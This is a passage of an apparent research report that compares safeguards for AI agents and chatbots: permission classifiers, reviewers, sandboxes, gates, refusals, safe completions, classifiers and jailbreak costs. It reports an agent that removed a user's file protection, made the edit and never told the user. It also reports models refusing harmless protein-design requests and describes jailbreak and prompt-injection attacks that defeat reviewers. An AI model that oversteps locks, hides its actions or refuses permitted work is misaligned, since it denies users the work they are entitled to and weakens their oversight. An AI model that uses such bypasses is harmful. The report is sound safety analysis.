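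In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but too readily inferred consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as permission for a force push, which can overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent test of auto mode that used only vague requests. The test set, AmPermBench, has 128 requests about running and maintaining software systems. The user's aim was always clear, but the request left open which target the user meant, how far the effects might spread or how risky the task was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of those that went too far (95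 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4).

Part of the problem was that the classifier never checks edits to files inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. Agents sometimes made such an edit instead of running a command to get the same result, most often in clean-up tasks, where the miss rate was 92.9 per cent. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it checked, missing 70.3 per cent of the harmful ones and blocking 31.9 per cent of the legitimate ones.

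Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's 17 per cent to the tasks, since every request in their set was deliberately ambiguous. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to an average working day, but they do suggest that auto mode is weakest when the user has been careless about scope. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, which may do better on such requests. The gap in coverage remains, because most edits inside the working folder are still exempt, according to Anthropic's current manual.

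The check also gives great weight to what the user asks for. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, tested auto mode on particular tool calls that an agent was instructed to propose. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction came from the system prompt, the standing text that sets out how a model should behave, but allowed all of them when the same instruction came from the user. This suits a safeguard meant to stop agents from going beyond what users ask for, but it offers little protection against a hostile user.

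Auto mode has become better at catching deliberate attacks. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public. Across the shared and withheld attacks, the proportion it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

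The attacks that Apollo held back are the better test, because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. On that set, the strengthened auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Those changes would lower a miss rate of 12 per cent to about 8 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the strengthened version, so it's unclear whether it also blocks more legitimate work.

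### Codex Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and Auto-review judges only the agent's requests to go beyond it. OpenAI's own account, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer, a separate agent, approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. After four of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Under manual approval, it would have had to stop and ask for all 720. OpenAI reports that, overall, Codex stops about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

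In tests, the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of requests that OpenAI staff had approved themselves. The remaining 0.9 per cent count as false positives only if the staff were right, and some may have approved requests without reading them. On synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of overreaches and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure for prompt injections falls to 90.2 per cent when destructive deletion and tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer approved some of these added cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

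OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7 per cent on overreach is not directly comparable with auto mode's 17 per cent, because OpenAI used synthetic overreaches and Anthropic collected real ones. The kind of test matters a great deal, since auto mode's miss rate on synthetic leaks was only a third of its rate on real overreaches.

The two checks also read different things. According to OpenAI's manual page *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, and can look up missing facts. It can therefore check where a job number came from, which auto mode's classifier often can't. It may also read text that an attacker has planted. In OpenAI's attack exercises, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped.

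Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Every scenario included planted text meant to turn the agent against its user.

| Agent | Successful attacks without the check | Successful attacks with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Most of the difference between the products appears in the column without the check. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack unaided, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop and the test provides little evidence about it. Many more attacks succeeded without Auto-review, and about 69 per cent fewer succeeded with it. That reduction isn't purely the reviewer's effect, because the mode without Auto-review also switches off Codex's sandbox.

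Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and its tests left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The score of zero in 720 came from running 72 scenarios ten times each. Runs of the same scenario are much alike, so the evidence amounts to 72 different attacks.

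### After a denial

Even a low false positive rate would make a check too disruptive to use if each denial ended the task. At 0.4 per cent, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Both companies therefore let the agent continue after a denial. A false positive then usually leads to one retry, and OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials.

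If wrongly denying a legitimate action wastes little time, that is a reason to make the check stricter. In the earlier example, if a wrong denial loses the full 5 minutes that a legitimate action is worth, auto mode's lenient second stage reduces the expected loss as long as a harmful action takes less than about 385 minutes to put right. If the agent recovers from a denial in half a minute, that limit falls to 39 minutes. Above the limit, using the first stage alone would give a lower expected loss, even though it blocks 8.5 per cent of legitimate actions.

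The cap on denials sends the user back to answering prompts after 20 denials in a session. At a false-positive rate of 8.5 per cent, false positives alone would reach that cap after about 235 checked actions. At 0.4 per cent, it would take 5,000. False positives also come in clusters, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a company's internal server will block every request to it.

If an agent can continue after a check denies an action, it has a chance to get the same result another way. The denial is a hard block on that one action only. Codex's denial message includes an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and to stop and ask the user if the agent can find no safer alternative. That instruction is only a warning because nothing in the message enforces it, although the next action may have to pass the check as well.

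*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes two ways agents responded to blocks on their edits. In one case, an agent working on a large code revision came to a file that the user had protected against changes. It removed the protection, made the edit and never told the user, although its instructions listed the protected files. In another, the agent looked into why its edit had failed, changed nothing and reported the block. A lock that the agent can remove adds friction but doesn't make the edit impossible. The two cases don't show how often agents respond in each way.

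The caps limit how often an agent can try. If each attempt at a harmful result had an independent 17 per cent chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43 per cent of the time. Real attempts are related, so a classifier that detects the first will often detect the second. But in Codex, any approved request resets the count of consecutive denials. For that or a similar reason, OpenAI added a second limit, and Codex now also stops after ten denials in its last 50 reviews.

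The rules are looser when nobody is there to ask. In Anthropic's March 2026 design, an unattended run ended when it reached the cap. According to the current manual, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work to a few false positives, but it gives a persistent agent more attempts.

### Warnings addressed to the agent

Researchers can measure how well an agent follows an instruction separately from the effect of any block. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had agents do office chores on a simulated computer, such as booking a spa session that a colleague had requested by email. In one task, the client's record listed her as 22 weeks pregnant and included advice to avoid water above 38 °C. Another page listed the session as being in a hot tub at 40 °C. Neither page mentioned a conflict, so the agent had to connect the two facts.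 Each task also had a harmless version, in this case with a cooler tub, which showed how much a safeguard reduced useful work.

The warning was a single sentence in the system prompt telling the agent to check the screen, before acting, for anything that made the action unsafe. The researchers tested it on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With the warning, the share of runs that ended in a harmful action fell from 77.6 to 55.5 per cent when the model acted without reasoning first, and from 50.0 to 28.3 per cent when it reasoned first. The model also completed fewer of the harmless tasks, by 5.4 percentage points without reasoning and 2.7 with it.

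Naming the danger worked much better. When the user's request mentioned the pregnancy and the temperature of the tub, the harmful shares were 7.4 and 2.1 per cent, though a user who knows enough to write that sentence hardly needs the safeguard. When the same sentence was in the colleague's email, which the agent read on the screen, the shares were 57.6 and 18.0 per cent.

The position of a warning may matter as much as its wording. Auto mode scans files and web pages for planted instructions and, if something looks suspicious, adds a warning to what the agent reads. Anthropic's published tests combine this warning with the classifier, so the warning's separate effect is unknown.

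Just before the model clicked to confirm a booking, the researchers asked it whether it should carry out the action as it stood. This question helped less than the general instruction, reducing harmful confirmations by 5.3 points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it. It helped more when the client's record was on the screen at that moment than when the fact had appeared in an email several screens earlier. People in the invoice experiment had a similar difficulty when the approval screen left out a file's history.

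Many agents had noticed the conflict. In 81 to 87 per cent of its harmful runs, a later build of the DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. A warning that only draws attention to a risk can't do much to stop an agent that describes the risk itself and still goes ahead.

Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much more cautious, and none of the five configurations that Zhou and colleagues tested caused harm in more than 3.6 per cent of runs. Some of this caution was inaction. Claude Opus 5.5 took no harmful actions but completed only 78.4 per cent of the harmless tasks, while most of the other general-purpose models completed well over 90 per cent. Training a model to be careful can thus make the agent itself hold back from harmless actions, and these false positives will not appear in any record of denials.

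### Gates that enforce the user's restriction

A gate applies whether or not the agent heeds it. Hossain and colleagues, who ran the invoice experiment, also tested the software behind their approval screens as a gate with no human reviewer. The software records which files each new file came from and compares a proposed action's effect with the restriction the user wrote, such as "summary totals only". It blocks the action if the restriction forbids it or the record is too incomplete to tell.

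The agents were two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each with 120 malicious and 120 harmless runs per setting. The gate reduced the number of runs in which Llama carried out unsafe actions from 52 to 6, and the number for Qwen from 58 to 7. Llama still proposed unsafe actions in 58 runs and Qwen in 64, the same as with the gate off.

| Safeguard | Harmful runs before | Harmful runs after | Share of harm stopped | Fall in harmless tasks completed |
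|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, DeepSeek without reasoning | 77.6% | 55.5% | 28% | 5.4 points |
| Warning, DeepSeek with reasoning | 50.0% | 28.3% | 43% | 2.7 points |
| Gate, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 5.0% | 88% | 3.3 points |
| Gate, Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 5.8% | 88% | 3.3 points |

The gate stopped two to three times as large a share of the harm for about the same loss of legitimate work, but it had an easier task. The spa agent had to work out that a hot tub could be dangerous, while the gate applied a restriction that the user had already written down. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with that restriction, so that the gate checked only whether an action was sensitive in general, Llama carried out unsafe actions in 27 runs instead of 6.

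The gate also needs a complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing, the number of runs with unsafe actions rose only from 6 to 8, but the gate blocked so many uncertain cases that agents finished just 76.7 per cent of the harmless tasks. An attack adapted to the gate raised the number of runs with unsafe actions to 12. Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations and passing uncertain cases to a person, with a note on what evidence is missing. That would add friction only where the software can't determine whether an action is a violation, and it would give the reviewer a smaller set of more suspicious requests.

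### What a sandbox holds in

A sandbox limits how much damage any action can do, without judging the action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage one failure could cause, and notes that the potential damage grows as agents gain access. In the cost formula, a check raises the catch rate and a sandbox lowers H. If a sandbox reduced the harm in the earlier example from 1,000 minutes to 100, allowing every action would lose 1.00 minute per action instead of 10. Adding a check with auto mode's March error rates would reduce the loss to 0.19 minutes.

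Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets commands change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The sandbox prompts the user about new addresses. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any program that a command starts. Both limits are necessary because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private files, and an agent that could change any file on the disk could change the settings that restrict the network.

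A stricter version runs the agent on Anthropic's servers and keeps the user's passwords and keys outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to send code to a shared repository, a separate program checks the request, including whether it goes to the branch set up for that session, and adds the real credential only if the request passes. An agent that misread "clean up old branches" should therefore be unable to delete a colleague's branch from the sandbox, even if it was sure the user wanted that.

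Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal use, according to *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), an unofficial summary of the announcement. The figure doesn't measure harm, but it shows that most prompts had concerned actions that a fixed boundary could make safe enough to allow without asking.

Sandboxes and automated checks both need someone to set their boundaries in advance. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration. Auto mode also needs setup. By default it trusts only the working folder and the repositories linked to it, so a company must list its other repositories, storage and internal sites. When an agent sends too many routine requests for review, OpenAI advises users to widen the sandbox for that work instead of teaching the reviewer to approve exceptions. Claude Code can also allow network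 access for a single command. The agent names the addresses it needs, the classifier judges them together with the command, and the permission ends when the command does.

Every sandbox also has openings. The lighter sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands, but the agent's built-in file tools and its connections to other services run outside it. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak whatever the agent can read. The data can leave by a permitted route, so a leak doesn't require a flaw in the sandbox. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.

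## Tests and user studies of chatbot refusals and softer answers

Neither a sandbox nor an undo function can contain the harm from a chatbot's dangerous answer, because that harm happens outside the computer after someone has read it. A safeguard on answers has to act before the user sees the text, and developers have options besides answering or refusing.

Someone who asks how thieves steal modern cars may be a thief, but is more likely to be a car owner, a novelist or a locksmith.

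| Response | What the person gets | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a warning | A full explanation and a note about the law | Warning |
| Partial answer | The common methods in outline, with advice on protecting a car | A block on the details only |
| Clarifying question | A question about why they want to know | Friction, since nobody verifies the reply |
| Handover | A reply from a more restricted model | Depends on how that model answers |
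| Identity check | A full answer after proof that they are a locksmith | Friction for locksmiths, a hard block for everyone else |
| Refusal with reasons | No answer, but an explanation and perhaps another source of help | Hard block |
| Bare refusal | One sentence declining to help | Hard block |

The last two are hard blocks only if attackers can't get around them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce an answer its safeguards should have stopped, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject. Testers keep finding them, so a refusal also works as friction, because getting past it takes an attacker time or money.

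### Safe completions

OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* why this works badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The company's o3 model gave full technical details in answer to one question about igniting firework material but refused another that asked for the same information. A yes-or-no rule also prevents a model from giving a general answer that would help a student without helping an attacker.

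The replacement, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead of the person. The model first learns from examples of three responses: a direct answer, general guidance without working details, and a refusal that gives a short reason and an alternative. In the next stage of training, it earns a reward for each answer it writes:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The model's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, each from 0 to 1. The safety score is lower for more severe breaches of OpenAI's policy. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. Suppose full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so their reward is 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would get 0.1, while an overview that scores 0.6 and 1 would get 0.6.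 An answer with slightly too much detail might score 0.8 and 0.5, and get 0.4. The model gets the highest reward by giving the most useful answer that stays within the policy.

OpenAI also rewrote the policy to judge a request by whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than by whether it resembles a request for advice on wrongdoing. The model may therefore describe car thieves' methods in broad terms. Stated intent still matters, so if a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

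This reduces the need to guess users' intent, because the novelist and the thief get the same overview without working instructions. The locksmith who needs those instructions learns where else to look but is otherwise no better off than after a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The first pair differed only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5, also differed in design, training data and general ability. An AI grader scored the answers, and human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour.

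In the controlled pair, the reviewers judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other in 30 per cent. The AI grader found larger safety gains for GPT-5, which scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but GPT-5 is a stronger model and might have improved without the new training. The controlled pair is better evidence of the training's effect, and it shows a small gain in safety and a large one in helpfulness.

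GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers were also less dangerous than o3's. On 620 requests related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. In the cost formula, GPT-5 therefore has a lower H, the size of the harm, as well as fewer misses.

Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the scale is defined. The AI grader had to give a flat refusal the lowest of four marks, while a refusal with good alternatives could earn the second-highest. The controlled pair showed a gain of more than one mark on malicious requests, but that doesn't mean users got what they wanted. Graders also scored each answer by itself, so the tests don't show how much someone could learn over a long conversation.

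Later work has kept firm refusals alongside softer answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers it towards adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities in biology and cybersecurity for "trusted defenders", so users must pass an identity check to get more than a partial answer.

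### Refusals of harmless requests

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's false positives, called over-refusals, with harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Two widely used sets are XSTest, with 250 such requests, and OR-Bench, with 80,000. In OR-Bench's comparison of 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually careful comparison of how 2026 models respond to requests about designing and analysing proteins. It contains 47 sets of three requests, and only the target changes within each set. The harmless version used a human protein with no security concern, the borderline version used a protein from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the riskiest version used a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled organism. Nineteen models answered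 each request five times in May 2026, and other AI models classified nearly all the answers. The table shows how often eight of the nineteen models refused.

| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% |
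| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Softer training has evidently not ended refusals at OpenAI. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 with what OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as the company's strongest safeguards, refused more than half of the harmless requests. Mistral Large 3, by contrast, rarely refused anything. It refused only once in 75 attempts on a separate set of 15 openly harmful requests, which any well-designed model should refuse.

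Weidener and colleagues rank the models by their refusal rate for the riskiest requests minus their rate for the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 comes first, with a gap of 78.7 points. This ranking counts every refusal of the riskiest requests as correct, although those requests also described legitimate research. A scientist who needs a protein that binds to a toxin might count the same refusals as errors. The ranking also gives no credit for partial answers, although nine of the 18 leading models often hedged or left out details instead of refusing the riskiest requests.

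The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is easier to judge because refusals of harmless requests more than doubled, while the earlier model had already refused every request in the riskiest group. On these requests, the stricter safeguard mostly added false positives. But the requests were direct, so we can't tell from them whether the change made Anthropic's safeguards harder to defeat.

Refusal rates varied as much with the task as with the target. Anthropic's models refused 10 per cent of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 per cent of harmless requests to design an enzyme. These refusals do more damage when a model runs a process with many steps. If each of five steps had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusal, the process would stop early about 41 per cent of the time. Weidener and colleagues cite a test of protein-design agents in which three of six models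 refused every task.

Some refusals are mistaken because the rule the user wants to evade is bad. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule whether it is just, unjust or absurd. Rich raises a similar worry about machines that prevent crimes without allowing justified exceptions.

### Classifiers around the chatbot

In the protein tests, 99.8 per cent of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests that a filter returned standard text, rather than a model weighing each case. Anthropic does use such filters. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check the chatbot's inputs and outputs, and stop the exchange if they detect forbidden content. They learn from synthetic examples based on written rules, which in this case cover chemical, biological, radiological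 and nuclear weapons.

The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the chatbot. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed by running a simpler check first, called a probe. The probe applies a simple formula to numbers that the chatbot already computes as it writes. In their worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. If the probe flags something suspicious, a separate classifier checks the request and the answer together, and the system combines its score with the probe's. As in Claude Code's auto mode, the first stage can be overcautious because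 it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. The table compares it with three earlier designs, which people tried to defeat for pay that depended on their results.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
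|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest result is the saving in computing. If the older system still added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run the chatbot, the newest one would add less than 1 per cent. The apparent fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent is harder to interpret, because the first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. The older system in the table refused 0.073 per cent of queries, so the improvement is modest.

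The evidence of greater resistance to attack is also weaker than it appears from the table. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, but they would reveal one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The systems also protected different chatbots, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between rounds.

The 0.05 per cent rate includes correct refusals, so the share of queries wrongly refused is at most 0.05 per cent. But a company could report a rate this low while its chatbot was nearly useless to a protein chemist. If one query in 2,000 concerned protein design and the system wrongly refused half of those, the refusals would add only 0.025 percentage points to the overall rate. There is some evidence for this concern, as Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests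 more often than the separate classifiers did.

### The price of defeating a refusal

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse requests took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second. The stronger safeguards increased the time needed about fortyfold but did not make misuse impossible, since AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

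The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies as much between subjects and companies as over time. A researcher in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* estimates that it takes about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others'. Requests outside the best-defended subjects can take about ten minutes even on a strong model. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. The developer's investment in safeguards matters far more, and some subjects are easier to defend because few people have innocent reasons to ask about them.

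In 2026, AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The earlier seven-hour result was for a different subject, so comparing the two times can't show that safeguards have stalled.

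Automation can bring the effort needed for a jailbreak back down. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside their paid programme defeated the two-classifier system in the table above, using automated tools and considerable effort. Companies use automation too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and it keeps searching after release.

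When attacks on a model are mostly automated, money is a better measure of the effort required than an expert's hours. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $58 across all the subjects tested and $24 for cybersecurity, and the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro at less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

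These prices apply to an attacker with little skill, and for some models expertise multiplied the number of successful attacks by ten. Unlike the tax in Weitzman's model, which people pay each time they pollute, the cost of a jailbreak falls mainly on whoever finds it. If that person spends $14,000 and shares the result with a thousand others, the cost comes to about $14 each, and further use costs almost nothing until the company repairs the weakness. Fast repair therefore matters as much as a high initial price. Fast repair is impossible for models whose files anyone can download, and AISI notes that people can cheaply remove the refusals from those models.

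Jailbreaking a model may also make its answers less accurate. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. That is an obstacle for someone who can't tell which answers are wrong. But the jailbreaks that AISI found left accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards, so defenders can't assume that a jailbreak will have this effect.

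Comparing these prices with the protein tests suggests a trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but in the protein tests the two companies' models refused 77 and 58 per cent of harmless requests, respectively. Google's and xAI's models refused fewer than 4 per cent but were cheap to defeat. The comparison covers only four companies, and for three of them the tests used different models. A model can also be overcautious without being secure, and Anthropic's classifier tests suggest that better engineering can reduce both refusals and vulnerabilities. Still, a buyer learns little from a low false positive rate without also knowing the price of defeating the same safeguard. An attacker who fails against one model will probably try another, so the capable model that is cheapest to defeat limits how much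 any single company's safeguards can achieve.

### How people rate refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people each rated eight chatbot answers. Every request came with an assigned reason for asking, either harmless or malicious. For example, someone might want classic jokes for a light-hearted book or to turn against a particular group. Each answer was a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a partial answer or full help.

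Participants liked full help best, even when they were playing someone with malicious aims. Partial answers came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as bare refusals did. Refusals with reasons and redirections fell between partial answers and bare refusals. Overall, the ratings depended heavily on how the chatbot answered and little on the assigned motive.

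The partial answers in this experiment differed somewhat from OpenAI's safe completions. Zheng and colleagues made them deliberately vague, with no statement that the chatbot was holding anything back, and describe the effect as an illusion of compliance. Some participants may have liked these answers because they didn't notice a refusal. A legitimate user who doesn't notice may rely on an incomplete answer instead of looking for a better one. OpenAI's reviewers also preferred the softer model, whose training rewards open explanations. This suggests that partial answers can be popular without concealment, although those reviewers were comparing answers to other people's questions.

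Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom gave partial answers of this kind. The reward models that developers use to score answers during training often ranked them below other refusals. OpenAI's change to the reward addresses that problem directly.

More recently, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving reasons still helps when refusals are frequent. In the experiment, 599 people each rated 18 responses from a chatbot that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. The chatbot refused because it lacked reliable information, not because the request was dangerous. Giving reasons made occasional refusals more acceptable, but not frequent ones. If the same holds for safety refusals, an explanation will help an ordinary user who is refused once a year much more than a protein chemist who is refused several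 times a day.

Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Occasional refusals didn't make them trust a chatbot's other answers more. People with a strong desire for definite answers judged refusing systems more harshly and were worse at telling true answers from false ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a refusal was right, and training a chatbot on satisfaction alone would teach it to answer when it shouldn't.

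Both experiments used prewritten answers to questions that weren't the participants' own. Someone with a real deadline might be much angrier about a refusal, or might rephrase the question. Neither experiment measured whether people kept using the chatbot.

### ChatGPT's silent handovers

In September 2025, users found that ChatGPT was answering some of their messages with a model they had not selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router could send a message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI had designed to handle such topics with more care. The router chose a model for each message separately, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

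OpenAI had first presented the router as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", as The Decoder reported, but the statement extended it to a much wider range of conversations. Many paying subscribers were furious. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that they could not switch the router off or easily tell when it had acted. One user complained of "silent overrides" and said adults should be free to choose a model that suited their tolerance for risk.

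This was a hard block on using the chosen model for that message, but the user could still get an answer. Users complained about both the loss of choice and the secrecy, and their complaints don't show which mattered more. Because the complaints come from people annoyed enough to post in public, they also don't show how many users objected or whether the stricter model helped anyone in distress.

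The reaction casts doubt on how well concealed safeguards would work outside a laboratory. Zheng's participants saw each vague answer once and had little chance to discover what it left out. ChatGPT's subscribers knew their usual model well enough to notice the change, and then had reason to wonder about every other answer. A short notice in the conversation would have ended the secrecy with almost no drawback. An option to switch back would have restored users' choice of model, but people in acute distress might be the most likely to use it.

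### Reminders in companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or partner, and many users become attached to them. Some lawmakers have responded by requiring regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, which count as warnings in this report.

A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) recommends that chatbots regularly tell users "I'm not human," arguing that people who remember this will be less likely to depend on them. But most users seem to know already. Researchers interviewed by MSUToday (2026) say that several studies have found strong attachments among people fully aware that their companion is a machine, and that there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent such attachments. Similarly, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found that teenagers who knew their companion was artificial still described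 guilt, obligation and grief.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper in which a researcher at the university and a colleague argue that reminders may also deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. The two don't reject reminders altogether, but think the wording and timing need care. Reminders on a fixed schedule would give the same message to someone asking for a recipe and someone describing a bereavement.

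This argument rests on related research, not on a trial of reminders. Studies of attached users show that knowledge doesn't prevent attachment in everyone, but they can't show how many other people a reminder would have kept from becoming attached. The possible harm hasn't been measured either. A randomised trial could vary how often reminders appear and track users' wellbeing and hours of use for several months.

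The objection that users already know what they are being told applies less to reminders to take a break. Someone can know that a companion is software and still lose track of three hours. The reminder may tell them something new, but it is still a warning, and the browser and prescribing trials give little reason to expect much from a warning that people see often and can dismiss at once. Namvarpour and colleagues instead recommend designing for the whole relationship, with user control over what the chatbot remembers and support for ending the attachment in a healthy way.

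## Usage records, interviews and incidents from deployed agents

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that people who use Claude Code on their own projects approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39 per cent of the time.

The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in a thousand showed a harmful command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts. To know whether people refuse the right things, we need a catch rate, the share of harmful commands they refuse. The best one from a coding session is still the 13.6 per cent recorded for Anthropic's paid testers, who had nothing at stake.

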